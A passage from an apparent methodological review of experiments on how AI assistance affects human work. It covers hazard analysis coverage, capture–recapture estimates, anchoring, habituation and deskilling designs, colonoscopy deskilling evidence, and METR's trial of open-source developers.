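Safety-case review is the easiest of these to score, because the experimenter can plant a flaw in the argument, such as a test report for an older version of the gate's software. An experimenter can also delete hazards from a finished analysis and ask reviewers what is missing, but this measures how well people check a list of hazards, which may differ from how well they write one.

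### Studies with people

Few controlled studies have compared people doing such work with and without a language model, and the two closest to the question used students. Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024), in *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, randomly assigned 162 civil and construction engineering students to look for hazards in building designs with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT identified about 40% more hazards. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the extra hazards were serious, or how many false ones came with them. An earlier study, *Leveraging ChatGPT to Aid Construction Hazard Recognition*, measured students' hazard recognition before and after introducing them to ChatGPT, so practice may explain part of any gain.

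Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, counted both kinds of error. In their pilot, 41 master's students judged 20 security threats to two software systems. The researchers had written ten realistic threats and ten bogus ones. One bogus threat was that an outsider could submit code to a GitHub repository, although GitHub's branch protection rules would prevent it. The researchers randomly assigned each student GPT-3.5, a diagram of how data flows through the system, both or neither.

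| | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| Model only | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |

The last column follows from the other two. Students with the model accepted about two more real threats and almost three more bogus ones than students without it, averaged over the two groups in each condition. They may simply have become more willing to accept any threat. Students with both the model and the diagram did barely better than guessing.

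All 21 students who had the model took its first answer, and only two of them had hands-on security experience. With about ten students per group, the differences between groups could also be due largely to chance. The researchers kept the conversations only for threats that students accepted, so they can't tell how often using the model led a student to reject a real threat. The pilot, run to prepare for an experiment with practitioners, tested whether people could judge threats that somebody else had listed, which is easier to score than how well they think of threats themselves.

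Other user studies are less relevant to this question. In *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (2024), ten people looked up information in an existing FMEA with either a chatbot or a spreadsheet. This task tests how well people retrieve hazards that engineers have already found.

### Studies of the model's output

Most of the 2025 and 2026 work evaluates the output of language models and includes no group of people working without AI. *SAFARI* (2026) is a benchmark of 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The nine models tested often described hazards plausibly but were poor at assigning the industry's standard risk levels. The best macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each level and then averages across levels, was 0.261 out of 1. The models tended to leave out critical details of the driving situation and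 to misjudge whether a driver could still control the car.

*FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024) found that models could correctly generate more than half of an FMEA's key content. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites an evaluation of four models in which only 19–37% of the HAZOP scenarios were valid. In *Auspex* (2025), a study with no comparison group, security experts rated AI-generated threat models and mostly agreed that the tool improved the experience of threat modelling.

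Such results can help an experimenter choose where to look for harm, though they don't measure how AI assistance affects engineers' work. If models are often wrong about what a driver can control, a trial should include hazards whose assessment depends on it.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of hazards on a reference list that an analyst finds. It is the same as recall, except that the reference list is known to be incomplete. To build the list, the experimenter collects the entries from all arms, merges those that describe the same hazard and asks a panel to judge each merged hazard. Merging first also helps blind the panel, because a hazard that several people reported no longer has one author's wording or formatting.

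A pooled list can't include a hazard that nobody thought of. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the failures that the two hospital teams had listed with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. Both teams could have scored well against a list pooled from their own work, even though that list would have lacked this problem.

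Not knowing the true number of hazards affects the comparison between arms less than the estimate of coverage. If analysts find an average of 15 valid hazards without AI and 18 with it, the ratio is 1.2 whether the true total is 30 or 60. But coverage with AI is 60% in the first case and 30% in the second. An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by choosing a type of system with an accident record, hiding the record from participants and adding its hazards to the pool. The record still leaves out hazards that have never caused a reported accident.

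Security researchers can instead use a program whose vulnerabilities are already known. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave two tools the architecture of two deliberately vulnerable applications. In its best configurations, the team's own AI tool, ThreMoLIA, covered 65 of the 70 known vulnerabilities, while Microsoft's threat modelling tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA's result for the larger application merged two configurations, which covered 54 and 52 of that application's 63 vulnerabilities separately and 58 together.

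No human analysts took part in the comparison, but a trial could give people the same diagrams and score their answers the same way. An expert would still have to decide whether a broadly worded threat matches a particular vulnerability. The trial would also need to count false threats, which Adamov and colleagues did not do.

### Serious, new and invalid hazards

Severity-weighted coverage gives more credit for serious hazards. If $w_h$ is the weight of hazard $h$, $R$ is the reference list and $F$ is the set of listed hazards that an analyst found, it is

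$$C_w=\frac{\sum_{h\in F}w_h}{\sum_{h\in R}w_h}.$$

Engineers often rank failures by multiplying scores out of ten for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, but Shebl and colleagues explain why the product is a poor weight. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second. The scores only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. A trial needs weights based on ratios of harm, such as counting one death as ten minor injuries, and researchers should report whether other reasonable weights change the result.

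Experts may also disagree on the scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study at a UK radiotherapy centre, individual staff differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scores for 17 of 34 failures. Several judges should therefore rate severity independently before discussing it.

Counting valid new hazards shows whether AI helps people think of hazards that experts overlooked. New hazards have to be identified against a fixed list, because the pooled list already includes every valid hazard that participants report. One solution is to have experts write a list before the trial and then count the valid hazards participants report that are not on it.

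Specificity deserves a separate score because a language model can easily reproduce a checklist. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), an experiment with 41 participants that did not test AI assistance, uses a simple three-level scale to rate the specificity of threat scenarios. A generic scenario comes directly from a standard list of threats. An outlined one adds some detail, such as a database that stores data as clear text, and a custom one is highly specific to the device.

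Invalid hazards need a written definition too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes AI tools that cite nonexistent safety standards and produce requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Validity can also depend on the method. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT listed a malfunction of the thermal control system as an STPA hazard for a communications satellite. STPA defines a hazard as a dangerous state of the whole system, so a component malfunction doesn't qualify, but the same entry would be acceptable in an FMEA.

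### Capture–recapture

The overlap between two analysts' lists can give an estimate of how many hazards neither has found. Biologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to count animals, and researchers first applied it to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

Suppose that Ana finds 12 hazards, Ben finds 10 and they have 6 in common. Ben has found 6 of Ana's 12, or half. If he found half of all hazards too, his 10 imply a total of 20. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards with $m$ in common,

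$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{12\times10}{6}=20.$$

Together they have found 16 different hazards, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that Ben is no more likely to find a hazard if Ana has found it. Suppose that both use the same AI, which steers them to the same hazards. They still find 12 and 10, but 8 are in common, so the estimate falls to 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. They have found only 14 different hazards, two fewer than before, yet by this estimate only one remains.

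If an AI helps two analysts find more hazards without steering them toward the same ones, the estimated total does not change. For example, if they found 15 and 16 hazards with 12 in common, the estimate would still be 20. Both arms of a trial analyse the same system, so the true number of hazards is the same in both. A clearly lower estimate in the AI arm therefore suggests that the AI is making people's lists more alike.

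Unaided analysts' lists also overlap too much, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the models substantially underestimated the number of defects. The hospital teams found 83 failures, and their lists give an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. Given this bias, 147 is safer to read as a rough minimum than as the true total.

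It matters whether analysts find different hazards, even when nobody needs an estimate of the total number of hazards. In the example, the average analyst finds 11 hazards with or without the AI, but the pair together finds 14 with it and 16 without it. A trial should therefore report how many different valid hazards two randomly chosen analysts from each arm find between them.

### Anchoring and the order of advice

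Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. An engineer who begins with an AI-generated list of 25 hazards under five headings may spend the session improving those entries and never consider hazards outside those headings.

A related task gives some evidence of this. In *The impact of LLM generated models on novice domain modelers*, 127 undergraduates had to identify the things that a piece of software must represent and how they relate. One group started from an AI draft that favoured precision, another from an AI draft that favoured completeness, and a third from nothing. The drafts improved some results, but students tended to rely heavily on them. A hazard trial could use the same two kinds of draft to test whether a short, accurate list interferes less with people's own search than a long one.

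Testing the effect of order requires one group that works alone before seeing the AI's list and another that sees the same list from the start. Both should have the same total time. A third group, unaided throughout, shows how much people add by returning to their own list.

The most informative outcome is how many valid hazards people find that are not on the AI's list. Suppose the AI lists 12 of 20 hazards. If people who see the list late find three of the missing eight and people who see it early find one, early advice has narrowed the search. The total number of hazards found might not show this, since the early group may also have copied more of the correct entries.

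People who see the list late may defend their first list and reject good suggestions, or make less effort if they know that help is coming. Giving everyone equal time also excludes a possible effect of AI in actual companies. *The Competence Shadow* suggests that managers who see an AI draft an analysis in minutes may cut the time engineers get to think about unusual cases. An additional arm with the AI and half the time would test the effect of such a cut.

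### An illustration: the car-park gate

The following design and all its numbers are invented. The experiment tests whether experienced engineers find more of a powered gate's serious hazards when they see an AI's list of hazards halfway through the analysis than when they see it from the start.

The experimenter recruits 90 engineers from at least ten companies. Each engineer has STPA training and three years of experience in hazard analysis. Everyone first analyses a lift door for 30 minutes. The experimenter ranks the engineers by score, divides them into groups of three with similar scores, and randomly assigns one member of each group to each arm. The engineers work individually. A trial of teams would need many more people, because each team would produce only one list.

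All participants get the same drawings, operating instructions and control diagram, and have 150 minutes. The unaided arm works alone throughout. The AI-late arm works alone for 75 minutes and then receives the list, while the AI-early arm has the list from the start. Everyone pauses at 75 minutes and saves their work, so the interruption is the same for all three arms. Everyone uses the same form, which has fields for the control action, the circumstances, the harm and the likely cause.

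The AI produces ten lists in separate runs, since a single list might be unusually good or bad. Three people in each AI arm receive each list. The experimenter also matches each list with three people in the unaided arm, who never see it, to compare all three arms on the hazards that the list omits.

Scoring then has five steps:

1. Before the trial, two experts write an advance list without AI and add hazards from accident reports about similar gates.
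2. Assistants who don't know the arms merge entries that share the same control action, circumstances and harm. "Child" and "cyclist" become one hazard unless they need different safeguards.
3. Three blinded judges decide whether each merged hazard could happen with this gate, would cause harm and is specific enough for someone to design a safeguard.
4. The judges rate the worst likely harm as death (weight 10), lasting injury (3) or minor injury (1).
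5. The experimenter calculates severity-weighted coverage for each participant and compares the AI-late and AI-early arms, having named this as the main result in advance.

Suppose the pool contains 40 valid hazards: 10 that could kill, 10 that could cause lasting injury and 20 minor ones. Thirty were on the advance list, and each AI list contains 24 of the 40 on average. These are the averages per person, except in the last two rows, which are for pairs:

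| | Unaided | AI late | AI early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid hazards found (of 40) | 17 | 25 | 27 |
| Potentially fatal hazards found (of 10) | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Severity-weighted coverage | 54% | 68% | 56% |
| Hazards found that the AI list omits (of 16) | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Valid new hazards (of 10) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Invalid entries | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Different valid hazards found by two people | 26 | 32 | 30 |
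| Capture–recapture estimate of the total | 36 | 35 | 30 |

Engineers in the AI-early arm find the most hazards but miss half of the potentially fatal ones. They also find fewer hazards outside the AI's list, which is consistent with the arm's low capture–recapture estimate. If coverage has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people, the 95% interval for the AI-late arm's 12-point advantage is about 4 to 20 points. The company should have its engineers work alone before using the AI.

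This conclusion applies to one gate, so the experimenter would have to repeat the trial with other systems before recommending the procedure for infusion pumps or chemical plants. The scores also cover only the written list. According to Shostack + Friends, a blog on threat modelling, much of the work's value comes from people taking part in it. An engineer who has worked out how the sensor can fail may later recognise the danger in a design change, while one who copied the hazard from an AI list may not. The experimenter could test this a week later by showing every participant a modified gate and asking them to identify, without the AI, what new hazards the change creates.

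## How the effect changes with repeated use

An experiment that lasts one session measures people only during their first hours with a tool, so it can't detect effects that appear later.

The benefit of an AI reviewer may grow over the first few months, as people learn which of its comments are worth reading. But they may also check less after a long run of correct verdicts. Many false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which people ignore warnings, including correct ones. People who leave a kind of checking to the AI also lose practice at it, which may only show when the AI is off or misses something.

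The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, seems to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It also reports that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. An AI that makes an obvious mistake in its first week of use might therefore have a different effect a year later than if it had not made that mistake.

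### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes by comparing people on the same date who differ in whether they have the AI now and whether they had it before. These are invented miss rates for code reviewers in the sixth month of a trial:

| | No AI this month | AI this month |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in months 1–5 | 20% | 12% |
| AI in months 1–5 | 26% | 18% |

Let $M_t(a,b)$ be the average miss rate in month $t$. Here $a$ is 1 if reviewers had the AI in every earlier month and 0 if they never had it, and $b$ is 1 if they have it in month $t$ and 0 if not. The four effects are then

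$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Global}_t&=M_t(1,1)-M_t(0,0)=18-20=-2\\
\text{Immediate}_t&=M_t(0,1)-M_t(0,0)=12-20=-8\\
\text{Habituation}_t&=M_t(1,1)-M_t(0,1)=18-12=+6\\
\text{Skilling}_t&=M_t(1,0)-M_t(0,0)=26-20=+6
\end{aligned}$$

The global effect compares using the AI all along with never using it, which is usually what a company wants to know. The immediate effect is the change when people first get the AI, and the habituation effect is the additional change from repeated use. The skilling effect compares people who have lost the AI with people who never had it. Negative numbers here mean fewer misses. Wang and Baiocchi score good outcomes instead, so their signs are reversed, and a negative skilling effect in their work means deskilling.

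In this example, two plausible short trials would overstate the benefit. A trial with new users would find that the AI lowers the miss rate by eight points. A trial that switched the AI off for half of the regular users would also find an eight-point difference (18% against 26%), because those users have become worse at working without it. The regular users' miss rate with the AI is only two points lower than it would be if they had never adopted it.

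The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Wang and Baiocchi argue that the signs of those two effects suggest what to change. If the AI does harm at first but repeated use helps, people should practise with it before they use it on real cases. If the AI helps at first but the benefit fades, regular retraining might help, as might showing the advice only where people are likely to benefit.

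The signs don't explain why a benefit fades. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out whether people are accepting too much advice or ignoring it. The experimenter could also plant errors in the AI's advice both early and late in the trial. Reviewers who have become complacent will accept more wrong verdicts than before, while reviewers with alert fatigue will reject more correct ones.

The global effect can also change for reasons unrelated to habituation. Wang and Baiocchi split the change since the first month into two parts:

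$$\text{Global}_t-\text{Global}_1=(\text{Immediate}_t-\text{Immediate}_1)+\text{Habituation}_t.$$

Suppose that the miss rate was 24% without the AI and 12% with it in month 1, and 20% without it and 18% with it in month 6. The AI's benefit has shrunk by ten percentage points, from 12 to 2. Six of those points are due to habituation, which raised the miss rate with the AI from 12% to 18%. The other four are due to reviewers improving without the AI, perhaps through ordinary practice, which left less for the AI to add.

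### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, an experiment needs people with each combination of past and present use. An ordinary staggered introduction has staggered starts but no stops, so it never shows what happens when people lose the AI. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge adds staggered stops, a group that always has the AI and a group that never does. With 100 reviewers and five months, it looks like this:

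| Group | Reviewers | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Start in month 2 | 10 | – | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in month 3 | 10 | – | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in month 4 | 10 | – | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in month 5 | 12 | – | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop in month 2 | 7 | AI | – | – | – | – |
| Stop in month 3 | 7 | AI | AI | – | – | – |
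| Stop in month 4 | 8 | AI | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in month 5 | 9 | AI | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Always | 12 | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |

The group sizes are rounded from Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which minimizes the worst-case total error across the four effects. In month 5, the skilling effect is the difference between the nine reviewers who have just lost the AI and the 15 who never had it. The immediate effect is the difference between the 12 who have just received the AI and the same 15.

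Those numbers are small because of the design. In month 2, 83 of the 100 reviewers contribute to the estimate of the global effect, because people who will start or stop using the AI later count as "never" or "always" until they switch. By month 5, only 27 contribute. In a simple trial where 50 people always used the AI and 50 never did, all 100 would contribute every month, and the confidence interval for month 5 would be about half as wide.

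The skilling effect is even harder to measure. With the figures used earlier for clustering (a miss rate of 20%, ten defects per reviewer and a correlation of 0.2), its standard error in month 5 is about nine points, so the trial would probably not detect a six-point loss of skill. A company that only cares about the effects after five months could assign 25 reviewers to each of four groups: those who never use the AI, always use it, start using it in month 5, or stop using it in month 5. This would reduce the standard error to about six points, and testing everyone before the trial would reduce it further.

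In the full design, reviewers who lose the AI in month 2 work without it for three more months. Their later results could show whether their skill comes back, although the design's formulas don't measure this.

Wang and Baiocchi restrict the method to discrete decisions, a single recommended answer and an algorithm that stays the same throughout. These conditions fit a tool that labels security alerts as malicious or harmless, but not a chat assistant, because its answers depend on what users ask and it may adapt to them. They think the same ideas apply to chat assistants, however. They also assume that colleagues don't influence each other's decisions.

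### Why randomising each case can mislead

In a trial that randomly decides, for each code change, whether the reviewer gets the AI, each reviewer has it about half the time, so no one uses it always or never. If half the exposure causes half the change in the example above, reviewers will miss 15% of defects with the AI (halfway from 12% to 18%) and 23% without it (halfway from 20% to 26%). The measured benefit will be eight percentage points instead of two. Adding more reviewers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

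Wang and Baiocchi work out the bias for three simple models of behaviour. They assume no skilling effect, so only the assisted decisions change. Let $p$ be the share of cases with AI, $\alpha$ the share of AI verdicts that are right and $\beta$ the strength of the change in behaviour. The last column shows the long-run bias in the estimated gain in correct decisions when $p=0.5$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$:

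| Model | What happens as exposure grows | Long-run bias | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People agree with the AI more, whether it is right or wrong | $-(1-p)(2\alpha-1)\beta$ | −8 points |
| Alert fatigue | People agree with the AI less as they see it make mistakes | $+(1-p)(2\alpha-1)(1-\alpha)\beta$ | +0.8 points |
| Gradual calibration | People agree more when the AI is right and less when it is wrong | $-(1-p)\beta$ | −10 points |

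If people gradually learn when to trust the AI, the trial understates its benefit because they learn this only half as thoroughly as they would in full use. If people develop alert fatigue, the trial overstates the benefit because they see only half as many mistakes as they would in full use. This overstatement is largest when the AI is right 75% of the time, because a more accurate AI causes less fatigue, and with a less accurate one it matters less whether people follow it.

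The result for automation bias is odd because it implies that the AI is more useful in full use than in the trial. It follows from the model's assumption that people's agreement with the AI doesn't depend on whether it is right. Under that assumption, an expert working alone can never be more accurate than an AI that is right more than half the time, and agreeing with it more always helps. Real experts may catch many of the AI's errors until they become complacent, and the AI can then be less useful in full use than in the trial, as in the miss-rate example.

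A biased trial can be the better choice if it is much more precise. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge estimated the average global effect with less total error than randomising each case only when there were at least 175 decision-makers and habits changed strongly ($\beta=0.2$). The double wedge needed about 830 people with $\beta=0.1$ and about 3,700 with $\beta=0.05$. For alert fatigue, it needed more than 5,800 even with the strongest change. Few companies have that many reviewers. However, randomising each case can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions. A company that needs only the global effect can avoid the bias altogether by assigning each person permanently to one arm.

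### How the design changes the judge

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a trial's design can change how people respond to advice. In their models, the probability that a judge follows an algorithm they disagree with depends on the cases the judge has already seen. This probability can rise as the judge sees the algorithm's advice more often. It can also fall if the algorithm labels more people high-risk than the judge can act on, or if the judge sees the algorithm make mistakes.

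Advice in one case can affect decisions in the next. Suppose that following an algorithm's advice in every case would raise the share of defendants facing strict conditions by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that a judge who has never seen the advice is 30% likely to follow it the first time, and a judge who always sees it is 70% likely to follow it. Permanent use would then raise the share by 21 points (0.7 × 30). In a trial that shows the advice in half of the cases, the judge would be 50% likely to follow it when it is shown, and the effect would be 15 points (0.5 × 30).

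Limited time biases the result in the opposite direction, so the trial overestimates the AI's influence. Security analysts who see the AI's verdicts on half of their alerts may have time to investigate everything it flags. Once they see its verdicts on all alerts, they may have twice as many flags and no extra time, so they will investigate a smaller share of them.

The experimenter also affects these results by choosing how readily the AI raises an alarm and how accurate it is, including how many errors to plant in its advice.

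Raji and Liu applied their models to data from the Dane County bail trial. They simulated two judges who each saw the advice in half of their cases, and compared them with one judge who always saw it and one who never did. The estimated effect on decisions differed between the two setups by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed the models' assumptions, so the result shows how sensitive the estimate could be, but not how actual judges behave. The simulation also measured the effect on decisions, which may differ from the effect on their quality.

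Raji and Liu also explain why the original analysis's test could easily have missed this kind of spillover. The test reshuffles which cases came with advice but keeps the share with advice at half. If the judge's behaviour depends on that share, the behaviour soon stabilises, and reshuffling makes no difference.

Their remedy is to randomly assign each decision-maker a share of cases to handle with AI, then randomly choose which cases those are. For example, a company could give some reviewers the AI on 25% of changes, others on 50% and others on all of them. If the AI's benefit differs between these groups, the company can't use a trial at 50% to predict the effect of full adoption. Each group needs many people, because otherwise a difference in skill could look like an effect of exposure.

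### Carry-over in crossover trials

In a crossover trial, the exposure comes in one block, so carry-over can distort the whole second half. Suppose that half of the reviewers work without the AI for three months and then with it, while the rest do the reverse, and the experimenter measures misses at the end of each half. With the long-use figures from the example, the results would be:

| Order | First half | Second half |
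|---|---|---|
| No AI, then AI | 20% | 18% |
| AI, then no AI | 18% | 26% |

The average miss rate is 18% with the AI and 23% without it, a benefit of five points. The true effect is two points, which the first half alone would show. If the AI had instead taught reviewers something, the averages would understate its benefit. For example, if reviewers missed 14% after the AI was removed, the average without AI would be 17%, and a helpful tool would look slightly harmful.

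Drug trials often leave a gap, called a washout period, between the two halves so the first drug can leave the body. A gap may also help reviewers get over their annoyance at false alarms or lose the habit of waiting for the AI's comments. But it can't undo learning, so a reviewer who has learned from the AI to look for a certain type of flaw will still know about it a month later. Lost skill may not return either unless reviewers practise without the AI during the gap, in which case the gap becomes a form of retraining.

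Tests for carry-over in a crossover trial are usually weak because they have to compare different people, which the crossover design is meant to avoid. A test that finds nothing therefore does not justify ignoring carry-over. If there is good reason to expect learning, it is safer to keep each person in one condition.

Only 51 (19%) of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review examined whether the effect of AI assistance changed with repeated use or lasted after the AI was removed, although at least one person in every trial used the AI more than once. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the search and screening, and a human reviewer corrected its classification on this point for 36 trials.

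### Does unaided skill decline?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

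| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who had got used to the AI may have become less focused and less motivated when it was off. They also point out that part of the benefit in randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy might come from the AI having made the control arm worse. In the later period, the AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but this was still below the original 28.4%.

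The before-and-after comparison isn't randomised, and a lot else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 left the result almost unchanged, but other differences could still have affected it.

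The detection rate can't show how often doctors missed adenomas, because nobody knows how many patients had them. A fall in detection both with and without AI could come from deskilling or from fewer patients having adenomas in the later period.

Chance may also have played a part. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its rate had been unusually high in the three months beforehand. The rate fell by 2.9 percentage points among the 14 male doctors, which wasn't statistically significant, and by 15.1 points among the five female doctors. Advanced adenomas matter more than other adenomas, and the average number found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

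*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear decline in the share of examinations that detected a polyp (a growth of any kind) of at least 5 mm. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
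|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing after with before was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate (0.69) but not a fall of about five percentage points. By the final phase, the inexperienced doctors had gained well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Neither study had a group that never used the AI during the same months, so neither can be used to estimate the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it.

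Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any decline may therefore disappear once people work without the AI for a while. The Polish situation is more relevant to a company whose reviewers use AI every day, because an outage would come during a period of regular use.

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice without the AI and separate audits of work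 with and without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

Selection can make it harder to tell how repeated AI use affects performance, as research on programmers shows. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, searched competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer quick debugging retries. Among newer programmers who reached the ICPC, an international university contest, those whose practice had shifted further toward these patterns tended to perform better without AI.

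This doesn't show that AI builds skill. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds exclude people who use AI to avoid practising, leaving those who use it to support their practice. The signs are also ambiguous, because a programmer who is simply improving will solve more problems at the first attempt too. An experimenter could avoid both problems by randomly assigning AI during practice and then testing everyone without it, including those who would never have qualified.

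## Running the experiment in live work

Habits and skills change over months of ordinary work, so researchers usually have to measure those changes in a live trial. Reviewers in a live trial check changes that will go into service, in code they know, with their usual tools and with colleagues who will complain if something breaks. But the experimenter loses control over who takes part, which tasks they bring, whether they follow their assignment and whether the AI stays the same. There is also no list of correct answers to score reviews against unless somebody plants defects or audits the work.

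Laboratory results may not hold in live work. In a randomised trial at Google, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 engineers did the same complex programming task. The researchers estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval, and warned against assuming that the effect would be the same with other tools or at other times. A trial of live work in early 2025 found that AI made developers slower. The two trials also differed in their participants and AI tools, so the setting may explain only part of the difference in results.

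An experiment can use real code and familiar tools without measuring the quality of the work. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar. Each participant reviewed the same two company pull requests, one with an assistant that offered a review at the start and one with an assistant that only answered questions. Participants generally preferred the upfront review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. But nobody reviewed without AI and nobody scored the defects found, so the experiment can't show which assistant helped participants miss fewer defects, or whether either was better than no AI.

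### METR's first developer trial

METR's two trials with software developers are the most instructive examples of randomisation in live work. They measured time, so they are more useful for designing a trial than for judging whether AI improves or worsens quality.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue.

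On issues where a coin flip determined that AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are far behind current ones. When they finished an issue, they submitted a pull request, made the corrections that the project's reviewers asked for and reported how long they had worked. They earned $150 an hour.

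The developers completed 136 issues with AI permitted and 110 without. Allowing AI increased the time per issue by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The novices in Microsoft's Security Copilot trial also overestimated their time savings.

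The forecasts also made the estimate more precise. For issue $i$, let $T_i$ be the actual time, $F_i$ the forecast time without AI, and $A_i$ 1 if the coin permitted AI and 0 if not. Becker and colleagues fitted

$$\log T_i=\alpha+\beta A_i+\delta\log F_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $e^\beta-1$ is the proportional change in time. The forecast accounts for much of the difference between easy and hard issues, and the coin flip can't have influenced it because it came first. A trial of code review could similarly ask reviewers to rate how difficult and risky a change looks before they learn whether they will have AI.

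Several things could have distorted the result, and Becker and colleagues checked them one by one:

- **Reported times:** On the issues with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own reports.
- **Unfinished issues:** Developers failed to complete seven issues without AI and six with it. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.
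- **Abandoned issues:** Developers deliberately dropped another 24 issues, 11 of them because they were too hard. The researchers found no sign that the assignment was the reason.
- **Larger tasks:** Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean that they did more. The difference was not statistically significant, and longer code isn't necessarily better.
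- **Order:** Developers chose the order of their issues after the coin flips. If they saved the AI issues for when they were tired, AI would look slower than it is. The researchers could not rule this out.

The researchers saw no obvious drop in pull request quality, but they did not count the defects left in the finished code.

### One data set, several results

Lijo, who also proposed comparing time saved with escaped defects, reanalysed the 246 issues and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is summarised:

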